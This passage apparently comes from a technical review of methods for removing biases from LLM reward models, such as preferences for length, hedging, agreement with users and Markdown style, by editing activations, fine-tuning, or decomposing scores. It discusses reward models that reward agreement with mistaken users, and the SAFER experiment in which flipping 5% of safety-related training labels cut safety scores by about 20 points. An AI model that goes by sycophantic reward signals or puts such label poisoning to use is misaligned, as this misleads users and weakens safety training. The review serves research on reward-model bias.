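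In one Skywork model, the hedging edit reduced the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points, but changed accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The margin of error around the average gap shrank in about the same proportion, from 0.60 to 0.17, so the gaps must also have become less spread out. The edit therefore seems to have scaled down the whole score by a factor of nearly four. This would happen if the direction estimated for hedging also tracked general quality.

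If the scaling was close to uniform, a developer could roughly restore the original signal for training a policy by multiplying all the scores by four. No single multiplier would work if some gaps between scores shrank much more than others.

There is some evidence that the hedging edit had its intended effect on RewardBench 2. In 257 cases, a reward model's preferred response changed after the edit. A language model rated each response from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty it expressed, without knowing which reward model had preferred it. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40.

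### Agreement with the user

Removing the direction for agreement was much less successful than the edits to length and hedging. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and how often a correct suggestion from the user fixed an answer the model got wrong on its own. On average, the edit lowered the rate of giving up correct answers from 44% to 38%, but it also lowered the rate of accepting useful corrections from 51% to 27%. None of the 20 combinations of model and question set showed an improvement in both rates.

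Some of this loss is to be expected when a model stops using the user's opinion as evidence. But on GSM8K, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave up correct answers more often after the edit (88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%) and accepted useful corrections less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). A weaker preference for agreement can't explain why it gave up more correct answers.

A slanted direction could explain both. Take the two-entry example from the theory, but suppose the model cares more about agreement than about quality, with w = (1, 2). If the examples of agreement are also more often correct, the estimated direction might again be (0.6, 0.8). Removing it gives

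w′ = (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

The edited model still rewards agreement, and it now penalises correct answers. A wrong answer that agrees with the user scores 0.56 higher than a correct one that disagrees, and a correct answer that agrees scores 0.08 lower than a wrong one that disagrees. Nobody has checked whether this happened in AllenAI-Llama-8B, but the result shows that removing an agreement direction can leave a model that favours agreeing with users who are wrong and disagreeing with users who are right.

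### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position simple biases, and agreement and writing style complex ones. A bias is simple if removing a linear direction corrects it well enough. To support this distinction with evidence from the activations, they removed one direction with INLP and compared linear classifiers trained before and after the removal. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

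For length, the first classifier's AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00, and the second's was mostly between 0.5 and 0.65. The exception was Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, whose second classifier reached 0.77, which suggests that the model represents length along more than one direction. Hedging and position became almost undetectable after one removal. For agreement, the classifiers had to distinguish cases where the model agreed with a wrong user from cases where it agreed with a correct one. The first classifier's AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77, so the two kinds of agreement look much alike at the last layer in most of the models. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest AUC and agreed with mistaken users least often, which fits the theory.

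The comparison isn't quite fair because the classifiers for length had an easier task. They separated long answers from short ones, whereas the classifiers for agreement had to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. An equivalent test for length would separate answers that are long because the question needs it from answers that are padded. Length might look complex on that test too, and agreement might look simple if the classifiers only had to distinguish it from disagreement. Whether a bias is simple therefore depends partly on whether the developer wants to remove the attribute's influence entirely or only where it is undeserved.

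The evidence that style is complex is weaker. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned unusually high probability compared with other language models, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. A linear classifier could partly detect style (AUC 0.66 to 0.85), but after one removal the AUC was below 0.54 in four of the five models. This resembles the pattern for position. Fein and colleagues argue that a global linear edit can't remove the signal because it comes from several sources that depend on the prompt, but the classifier results don't establish this.

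### Choosing among 64 responses

The researchers also tested the length edit in best-of-N selection. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge answers. For each prompt, each reward model selected the response it scored highest.

The edit was compared with *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), a correction that uses only the scores. This method treats a score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that varies slowly with response length. It fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses and subtracts that curve from the scores. It treats the whole trend as bias, even if longer responses in the sample really were better.

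Removing the direction reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04, compared with 0.12 after the regression. After an adjustment for length, the edited version's choices beat the original's in four of the five models, with win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, won only 46.2% of its comparisons after the edit. Its scores had already depended little on length, and the direction for this test came from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt, without keeping their quality equal, so the edit may have removed more useful information than bias.

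On GSM8K, where the chosen answers can be checked, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The entire gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. The regression, by contrast, lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and raised its correlation between length and score from 0.03 to 0.15. It had fitted a trend across different problems, and so corrected a bias that hardly existed within each problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests whether selection exploits some other attribute after the same two corrections, a danger that grows when a policy trains on the scores.

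### Edits inside the network

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited earlier layers, where the risk of damage is greater. They tried two methods on six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and looked for differences between the two in the first ten layers.

Sun and colleagues' main method uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original language model. Sun and colleagues picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, set them to zero, and passed the reconstructed activations to the next layer. On RM-Bench, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points, accuracy on easy ones fell by 5.1, and normal accuracy, where the styles match, fell by 1.0.

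The cruder method subtracts the average difference between the Markdown and plain-text activations at each edited layer. This left the six models with overall accuracies between 47.6% and 59.5%, most of them close to guessing. Sun and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between format and quality. That may be partly right, but the method also subtracts the same vector from every text, with or without Markdown, and repeats this at each edited layer. In the Skywork model they tested, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy comparisons and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard ones, so the model had acquired a strong preference for plain text. The experiment shows that a careless early edit can badly damage a model, but it doesn't show that removing a direction properly would fail.

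Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited single neurons instead. They studied two reward models, GRM (two billion parameters, built on Gemma) and FsfairX (built on Llama 3), and five response attributes: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They computed the rank correlation between each attribute and each neuron's activation at the last position, using 500 examples from RewardBench. Whenever the model scored a response, they fixed the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations at their median activations.

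Fixing neurons at their median values has the same advantages as mean ablation, and in the researchers' tests it worked better than setting them to zero. But a neuron that correlates with length may also respond to thoroughness, and fixing it would then remove both signals.

Shinoda and colleagues used the same 500 examples to tune how many neurons to fix for each attribute. They ended up with 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). The search probably favoured settings with high accuracy, and if so, it would have tended to pick edits that left most rankings unchanged.

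On the rest of RewardBench, accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% in GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% in FsfairX. Out of roughly 2,500 rankings, GRM got about four more correct and FsfairX about three more. FsfairX has a length bias on this benchmark. Before the edit, it was right 95.1% of the time when the better response was longer and 77.9% of the time when it was shorter. The bias remained after the edit, when the figures were 95.3% and 78.0%.

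Two simple corrections did much more. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the other is the regression on length. Each more than halved the difference between the two figures for FsfairX, and they raised its overall accuracy to 89.7% and 90.1%. But they lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs in which the better response is longer. Shinoda and colleagues cite avoiding this trade-off as an advantage of their own method.

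### Precise, or just small?

An edit that hardly changes the targeted preference will hardly damage anything else, so judging an edit's precision requires comparing the size of the intended change with the size of the side effects. RM-Bench makes this comparison possible. If style didn't affect a reward model's scores, its accuracy would be the same on easy and hard comparisons, so the difference between the two accuracies measures its reliance on style. The change in accuracy on normal comparisons measures the side effects.

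| Edit | Reward model | Easy minus hard, before | Easy minus hard, after | Change in normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons fixed at medians | GRM | 41.0 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| Neurons fixed at medians | FsfairX | 38.6 | 39.9 | 0.0 |
| Length penalty | GRM | 41.0 | 32.8 | +0.1 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | 38.6 | 22.8 | +1.4 |
| Regression on length | GRM | 41.0 | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| Regression on length | FsfairX | 38.6 | −20.4 | −1.6 |
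| Ten autoencoder features removed | Average of six | 41.9 | 29.5 | −1.0 |
| Features chosen on another model | Tulu | 58.0 | −8.1 | −10.4 |
| Average difference subtracted | Skywork | 41.6 | −60.7 | −20.9 |

Fixing neurons caused no damage, but it changed very little, and in FsfairX the reliance on style rose slightly. The length penalty reduced that reliance more in both models without lowering normal accuracy. These results don't suggest that the neuron edit is unusually precise. A larger edit might be, but the experiments don't include one for FsfairX.

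Shinoda and colleagues treat lower accuracy on easy comparisons as harm, while Sun and colleagues treat most of it as the loss of a shortcut. The second view fits the RM-Bench results better, though not for every model. After the regression, GRM scored 69.5% on easy comparisons, 70.2% on normal ones and 67.0% on hard ones, close to what we would expect from a model unaffected by style. FsfairX scored 59.6%, 74.1% and 80.1%, so the same correction gave it a new bias toward plain, short answers, which explains its drop on easy comparisons.

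The largest changes in the table came with the most damage, but the damage also depended on which features were removed. When Sun and colleagues edited Tulu, another of the six models, by removing features they had chosen on Tulu itself, its normal accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Removing features they had chosen on Skywork lowered it by 10.4 points and reversed Tulu's preference for elaborate style. The two models share a backbone and probably represent Markdown in similar ways, but their scores depend on those features differently.

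The best evidence that the edit is precise comes from Sun and colleagues' experiment varying the number of features removed from Skywork. As they increased the number from 5 to 50, accuracy on easy and hard comparisons moved closer together, while normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. A fair comparison of methods would adjust each one to reduce reliance on style by the same amount, then measure which kept the most normal accuracy.

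### Policies trained on the corrected labels

Shinoda and colleagues also used their reward models to produce training data. For each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses, and the best and worst became a preference pair. They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on preference pairs labeled by each reward model, with and without the edit.

The edit raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four combinations, by between 0.4 and 4.4 points. The unadjusted win rate rose in three of them. Scores on MT-Bench, where a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, rose in two and fell in two. In every combination, the length penalty gave a higher adjusted win rate than the neuron edit but a lower unadjusted one, so which method looks better depends on how much one corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

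It is unclear why the edited labels helped. In GRM's labels, the share of pairs with the longer response preferred fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the preference for exclamation marks fell too. In FsfairX's labels, the share rose from 63.2% to 63.4%, and four of the five biases were slightly stronger after the edit. The policies trained on them still gained 1.7 and 2.4 points in adjusted win rate. Less biased labels can't explain those gains, so either the edit improved the labels in some other way or the gains are ordinary variation between training runs. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by −0.3 to +1.0 points.

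The policies' responses changed about as little as the scores had. Gemma's answers to the MT-Bench questions were less than 2% shorter when it trained on labels from the edited GRM instead of the original. With the length penalty, they were 22% shorter, and shorter than Gemma's answers before any DPO. The average number of exclamation marks per response also rose from 0.50 to 0.66, although the penalty depends only on length.

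## Retraining a reward model to change one preference

Unlike editing the reward head, further training usually changes the backbone's weights too. It can therefore create a distinction that the old activations lacked, such as one between deserved and undeserved agreement. But it can also change features that unrelated judgements depend on, and restoring the old head won't undo those changes.

### How a comparison reaches the backbone

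Suppose the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair have activations h⁺ and h⁻, and the model gives the wrong ranking probability m. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a step of gradient descent changes the head w in proportion to m(h⁺ − h⁻), which moves it towards whatever distinguishes the two activations. The step also changes the backbone so as to push h⁺ in the direction of the current w and h⁻ in the opposite direction, both in proportion to m.

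Training can't change the backbone's activation for one response alone, because the same weights process every text. If the rejected response is flattering, the changes that lower its score will also tend to lower the scores of responses with similar features, such as a polite and correct answer. The loss counteracts this only if the training data include pairs in which the polite answer is preferred.

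At the start of ordinary reward-model training, the head's weights, w, are random, so the first updates push activations in a meaningless direction. This may damage useful features before the head has learned anything. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found this effect in image models, and tests a remedy. Developers who change the data and retrain from a language model still face the problem, while those who fine-tune a finished reward model mostly avoid it because its head already works.

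The remedy is to keep the language model's output matrix alongside the reward head and train both on the same activations:

loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss

The text loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response, so the backbone has to preserve what it needs for writing. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01 by default. Their main experiments used Gemma 2B and compared three ways of training a reward model:

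| Accuracy (%) | Comparisons like the training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 pairs, backbone frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 pairs, backbone trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 pairs, trained with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 400,000 pairs, backbone frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 pairs, backbone trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 pairs, trained with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

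Training the backbone on 8,000 pairs improved results on familiar comparisons but lowered the score on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, by 3.7 points. We would expect this if training had damaged features from pretraining. But there was no such drop on MT-Bench, and with 400,000 pairs the trained backbone did better on all three tests. The damage seems to matter mainly when data are scarce, as they usually are when a developer wants to change one preference.

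The text loss improved accuracy in all these comparisons, but preserving the ability to write may not be why. In a test with Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, adding the text loss raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning group from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident scores, reached 79.7%. One version of the text loss lowered Gemma's reasoning accuracy from 64.8% to 51.2%.

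These results are from 2024 and cover only models with at most eight billion parameters. They measure general accuracy, not whether one preference changed without the others. A text loss may also preserve unwanted preferences from the backbone, as Christian and colleagues suspected in their work on inherited values.

### Fine-tuning against a bias

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, fine-tuned four trained reward models to reduce their preferences for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The models had learned some of these from the original preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time.

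To make the new training pairs, they took existing pairs in which neither response had the attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The reward model then learned to keep preferring the chosen response. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough for each attribute.

The models were tested on pairs of responses meant to differ in only one attribute. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compared these two rewrites so that both contained any traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. In the table, the second column gives the change in how often the models preferred the version with the attribute, and the third gives the change in how often the models disagreed with the human majority. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

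| Attribute | Preference for the attribute (points) | Disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

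All five preferences became weaker, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from reduced disagreement on vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement may have risen slightly, though the intervals include zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the models' preference for lists already matched people's, and their preference for sycophancy was already weaker than people's, so any reduction was an overcorrection.

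The training pairs make overcorrection likely, because the attribute always appears in the response that annotators rejected. The new pairs never show a better response that is long or contains a list, so nothing in them keeps the model from going past neutral and penalizing these attributes. Training against length seems to have overcorrected similarly in the newer models that Fein and colleagues edited. For sycophancy, though, the human majority is a questionable standard, because a developer who thinks people like flattery too much might welcome a model that disagrees with them more often.

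Average RewardBench scores hardly changed after training against a single attribute, and fell by only about 0.9% after training against length, jargon and vagueness together. The combined training reduced disagreement by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness. These reductions are close to those from training against each attribute separately, even though the combined set had fewer pairs for each attribute, so the three corrections probably don't interfere with one another much.

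That is only indirect evidence about off-target effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how training against jargon changed the preference for jargon, but not its effect on the preferences for lists or agreement. They already had the materials to score each fine-tuned model on the pairs for the other four attributes, which would have given twenty measurements of off-target effects for each original reward model.

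### Selecting pairs by their features

*SAFER* changes a reward model's safety preferences by altering a small part of its training data. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a reward model and looked for features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses. They kept 32 of these after GPT-4o rated how closely each related to safety. They then used these features to estimate how much each of about 102,000 training pairs taught the model about safety.

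They then flipped the labels of the few pairs that taught safety most strongly, or removed a few that seemed to teach it badly, and trained new reward models on the changed data. For comparison, they chose pairs at random or by the size of the original reward model's score gap. The models had one billion (1B) or three billion (3B) parameters, and the scores come from RewardBench.

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
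|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% flipped, chosen by features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 5% flipped, chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 4% removed, chosen by features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| 4% removed at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |

Flipping pairs chosen by features lowered safety scores by about 20 points without lowering chat scores. Flipping the same number of pairs chosen by score gap did less damage to safety but far more to chat, probably because a large score gap often reflects general quality. The side effects of retraining therefore depend heavily on which pairs are flipped.

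The results for improving safety are less convincing. Removing 4% of the pairs raised safety scores by less than two points. Removing a random 4% raised the larger model's chat score by 3.6 points, so differences of a point or two between training runs may be noise.

In another experiment, researchers multiplied a single safety feature's activation by five in a finished reward model, then rescored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The scores of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 on the safety pairs and 0.02 on the chat pairs. Since multiplying an activation of zero has no effect, this suggests that the feature is rarely active in ordinary chat, as a contained edit requires.

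Besides safety, *SAFER* measures only chat ability, so the reward models might have become worse at judging mathematics or code, or more inclined to favour long answers, without any change in the table. The training data were all about safety, so much of the models' ability to judge chat probably came from the backbone. In a dataset that also taught other skills, flipping a pair chosen for its safety features could remove training signal for one of those skills.

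### Before and after a values dataset

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both started from the same backbone and trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries. The later model also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had both models score its 160,800 pairs:

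| Change in the model's ranking | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the human label both times | 48% |
| Disagreed before, agreed after | 26% |
| Disagreed both times | 18% |
| Agreed before, disagreed after | 8% |

Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, but the later model still disagreed with the label on 26% of the pairs it had trained on. About one pair in twelve went from right to wrong, which is roughly one in seven of the pairs the earlier model got right.

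In some of these losses, the later model may have been right and the human label wrong. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo which response in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 47% of those that the later model newly got wrong. The later model had also learned from two kinds of comparison with different standards, a mixture that lowered accuracy in Tanwar and Atanasova's small models too.

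A second analysis comes closer to measuring untargeted preferences. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 attributes: helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 that the training was not meant to teach. Revel and colleagues then used regression to estimate how many points each attribute added to the score, with the other attributes and the prompt held constant. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended, but the effect of eloquence, one of the 17, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores cover similar ranges, so a change of scale doesn't explain the drop.

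The regression can't show that training changed how strongly the model rewards eloquence itself, because the responses weren't controlled rewrites and eloquent ones may differ in ways that the 19 attributes don't capture. The training also wasn't a targeted edit, since the new comparisons reflected everything the annotators liked. But unlike a single accuracy score, this analysis could detect a shift in a preference that no one was trying to change.

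### Forgetting after successive updates

Developers may update a reward model several times, as users' tastes change or as policies produce new kinds of response. The new training comparisons rarely cover everything the model learned from the old ones, so the loss does not penalize the model for forgetting the rest.

One example comes from robotics, where reward models score physical situations and actions but can learn from comparisons in the same way. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a drawer-closing reward model on 200 simulated preferences for closing the drawer from the right. The updated model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations. A robot trained on it learned to avoid the left side but often lost the ability to close the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

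Their remedy is a low-rank adapter. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Only A and B change during training. The researchers used a rank of 16, so in a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, A and B together have 8,192 entries, compared with 65,536 in W₀. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged at first. Deleting the adapter restores the old model exactly, but while the adapter is active, BA can change the score of any input.

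The researchers compared the adapter with ordinary fine-tuning on six simulated tasks, each with a smaller and a larger set of preferences. The adapter did better on the original task in all twelve comparisons, and better on the new style in eight. With few preferences, it sometimes preserved the old behaviour partly because it learned less of the new. On the drawer task with 200 preferences, the adapter scored −94 on style and fine-tuning scored −18 (higher is better). With 400, the adapter did better on both the original task and the new style.

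They also trained a four-legged robot to follow a person while staying on one side. It completed the original task in 65% of 20 trials with the adapter and in 10% with ordinary fine-tuning. A third method, which generates extra training comparisons from the robot's unlabelled behaviour, reached 75% but had near-collisions in 40% of trials, four times the adapter's rate. In the drawer simulation, the updated reward's distance from the original was 0.216 with the adapter and 0.327 with fine-tuning.

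These reward models are tiny networks with three hidden layers, and adapters may protect a language-based reward model less. Yang and colleagues used adapters throughout their main experiments, and apparently also for the 8,000-pair models, but training the backbone of those models still reduced accuracy on HHH-Alignment. Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned with adapters, which may partly explain why RewardBench performance fell only slightly, but we can't tell how much the adapters helped without a comparison to full fine-tuning.

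Another remedy constrains the direction of each update instead of its rank. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses this for a model that scores generated images. The original model, HPSv3, had learned from images by older generators, and the researchers wanted to add about 212,000 comparisons of images from a newer one. At every training step they compute two gradients, g from the new comparisons and g₀ from a batch of the old ones. If the two are compatible (g · g₀ > 0), they use g unchanged. Otherwise they use

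g′ = g − (g · g₀ / |g₀|²) g₀

This removes a direction from a weight update instead of an activation. For example, if g = (−1, 2) and g₀ = (1, 0), the first entries have opposite signs, so removing the component of g along g₀ gives g′ = (0, 2). A small enough step along g′ barely changes the average loss on the old batch.

After this stage, accuracy on the older comparisons was about 77%, roughly the same as HPSv3's. The typical spread of scores rose by only 3% for groups of images from an older generator, but doubled for images from the new one. Both results suggest that the model kept most of its earlier capabilities. The finished model reached 86.7% on the older comparisons, almost ten points above HPSv3, but it also had a newer backbone and a second stage of training, so that gain can't be attributed to the projection.

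The projection protects only the average loss on the old batch, so an update can strengthen one old preference and weaken another without changing that loss. To protect particular preferences, a developer could keep a separate batch for each and remove every conflicting direction from the update, though protecting many preferences would restrict the intended change more. The method also needs the old data, and it protects any unwanted preferences the model learned from them.

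### Was any of these changes contained?

None of these studies measured enough untargeted preferences to establish that retraining changed only its target. *SAFER* has the clearest contrast between a large intended effect and a stable score elsewhere, but that score covers one broad ability. Marta and colleagues show that a reward can keep its original purpose after an update, but they studied a robot's task, which is much narrower than the range of things a language-based reward model judges. Revel and colleagues examined the most attributes and found that at least one they hadn't targeted changed considerably.

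The small change in average RewardBench score after Bharadwaj and colleagues' fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model kept its general capabilities, because an average can hide a large loss on one kind of prompt. Overall accuracy hid such a loss after Wang and colleagues' reweighting.

A better test would combine the long list of attributes in *SEAL* with the controlled rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and score every pair before and after the update. It would need more than 100 pairs per attribute, because with 100 the confidence intervals above extend 10 to 15 points in each direction, and an off-target shift of 5 points would be too small to detect. By the same formula, an interval of 3 points in each direction would take about 2,000 pairs, or fewer if the analysis accounted for both models scoring the same pairs. Most of this test would be inexpensive, because human judgements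 are needed only to decide whether a changed preference is an improvement, not to detect the change.

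## Reward models built so that preferences can be changed separately

Preferences may be entangled because the attributes are correlated, as length and information are, or because a reward model has to combine them all into one score. If the single score is the cause, a model with a separate control for each preference should avoid many off-target effects. Researchers have built several such models, most of which freeze the backbone and add the controls on top of it.

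*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the reward head, partly to save computation and partly because earlier work found that retraining just the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an image reward model that Meta built on top of a text reward model. Keeping the text model frozen generally improved accuracy, especially on judgements that depended on knowledge. Freezing preserves that knowledge, but the reward score may still not use it.

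### Nineteen labelled scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM from an already trained single-score reward model with eight billion parameters. They froze its backbone and replaced its head with a linear layer that outputs 19 scores, which they fitted to ratings from eight datasets. Five of the scores predict ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Others predict ratings of honesty, safety or code readability.

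A small gating network uses the activation at the end of the prompt to assign each score a weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Wang and colleagues trained this network on preference pairs and kept the rest of the model frozen. A developer could change a preference by adjusting its weight, or refit one of the 19 scores without changing the others.

For any one prompt, though, the result is still a single linear score:

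R = Σ gᵢ (wᵢ · h) = (Σ gᵢ wᵢ) · h

Here gᵢ is the weight of score i and wᵢ is its direction. The 19 scores therefore can't separate two attributes that h doesn't separate. They still help because their weights can differ between prompts, so a developer can correct the weight on length for summaries without making it wrong for tutorials. Each attribute also has its own ratings, so the scores don't depend on inferring from pairs of responses which attribute made one better.

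The labels on the scores don't precisely describe what the scores measure. ArmoRM has one helpfulness score based on human ratings and another based on GPT-4 ratings, because the two kinds of rater followed different instructions. A developer who wants to change "helpfulness" has to choose one of these scores or change both. The model learned its code scores only from programming answers but computes them for every response, so it is unclear what the code readability score measures when a response contains no code, such as a poem.

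### Subtracting verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity. Since the weights can't be negative, the gating network had no way to cancel this out. They therefore adjusted each score before mixing:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Suppose, for example, that the dataset contained only four responses:

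| Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Helpfulness − 0.7 × verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

When λ is 0.7, the adjusted score's correlation with verbosity is exactly zero, whether we compute it from the values or from the ranks. But B now ranks above D, which is an improvement if D was padded and a loss if D was longer because it answered more of the question. The formula can't distinguish these cases. Because the original helpfulness score had a correlation of 0.87 with verbosity, the adjusted score's correlation with the original is √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.50. The same limit applies to concept erasure.

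Both scores are linear in h, so the adjustment replaces wᵢ with wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity, which is why it resembles concept erasure. This edits the reward head before anyone uses the model.

The final score may still correlate with verbosity even when none of the adjusted scores do. The sum of two scores can have a rank correlation with verbosity that neither score has alone, and the gating network mixes the scores differently for each prompt. Fein and colleagues' objection to corrections fitted on pooled data also applies to this adjustment, and the correlation may return in the responses of a policy trained on the score.

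ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its backbone. It was more accurate on reasoning (97.3% vs. 86.4%) and hard chat (76.8% vs. 65.1%), but less accurate on ordinary chat (96.9% vs. 99.4%). This comparison doesn't show which part of the design helped. The gating network's training data included 80,000 pairs from a dataset on mathematical reasoning, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

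Wang and colleagues don't report how ArmoRM performs without the verbosity adjustment, or what happens to the other preferences when someone turns one score down. Nadaf found that quality directions inside ArmoRM overlap, which is a reason to expect side effects. Nadaf's library can extract all 19 directions separately, so it would be easy to measure the angles between them.

### Controls from principal components

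ArmoRM needs ratings for every attribute. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Decomposed Reward Model, an attempt to find separate preferences using only ordinary comparisons.

They passed about 550,000 response pairs through a frozen backbone and computed the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for each. Principal component analysis (PCA) then found the direction along which these differences varied most, the perpendicular direction along which they varied next most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward head, and the researchers kept the first 100. To adapt the model to a new preference, they measured each head's Bradley–Terry loss Lᵢ on a few example pairs and combined the heads with these weights:

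w = Σ kᵢ wᵢ, where kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ)

Luo and colleagues justify PCA by arguing that training on pairs produces a head that is approximately a principal component. This argument doesn't seem to work, so the case for the method depends on its results. They assume that the differences between chosen and rejected responses average to zero, but the average is the consistent part of the difference, which a linear head mainly learns from. If the average is zero, the approximation 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ − t/4 gives Cw = −8μw, where C is the covariance matrix and μ is a positive penalty on large weights. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0.

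The researchers tested it on RewardBench and on five categories of RPR, a benchmark in which the better response depends on a criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. They fitted separate weights for each category, using 15 examples per category for RewardBench and five for RPR. For comparison, they also trained a single head on the full dataset and reweighted two kinds of random directions. The table shows results for the better of these two kinds.

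| Accuracy (%) | Single head | Random directions, reweighted | Principal components, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 2B, RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |

These results support the idea that the single score causes part of the problem. On humour, the single Gemma head was right 69.0% of the time, while the reweighted components reached 97.5% using the same activations. The backbone's activations already contained the information, but one fixed set of weights couldn't suit every category. Random directions provided at least two thirds of Gemma's gain on both benchmarks, so much of the benefit came from using different weights for each category rather than from PCA.

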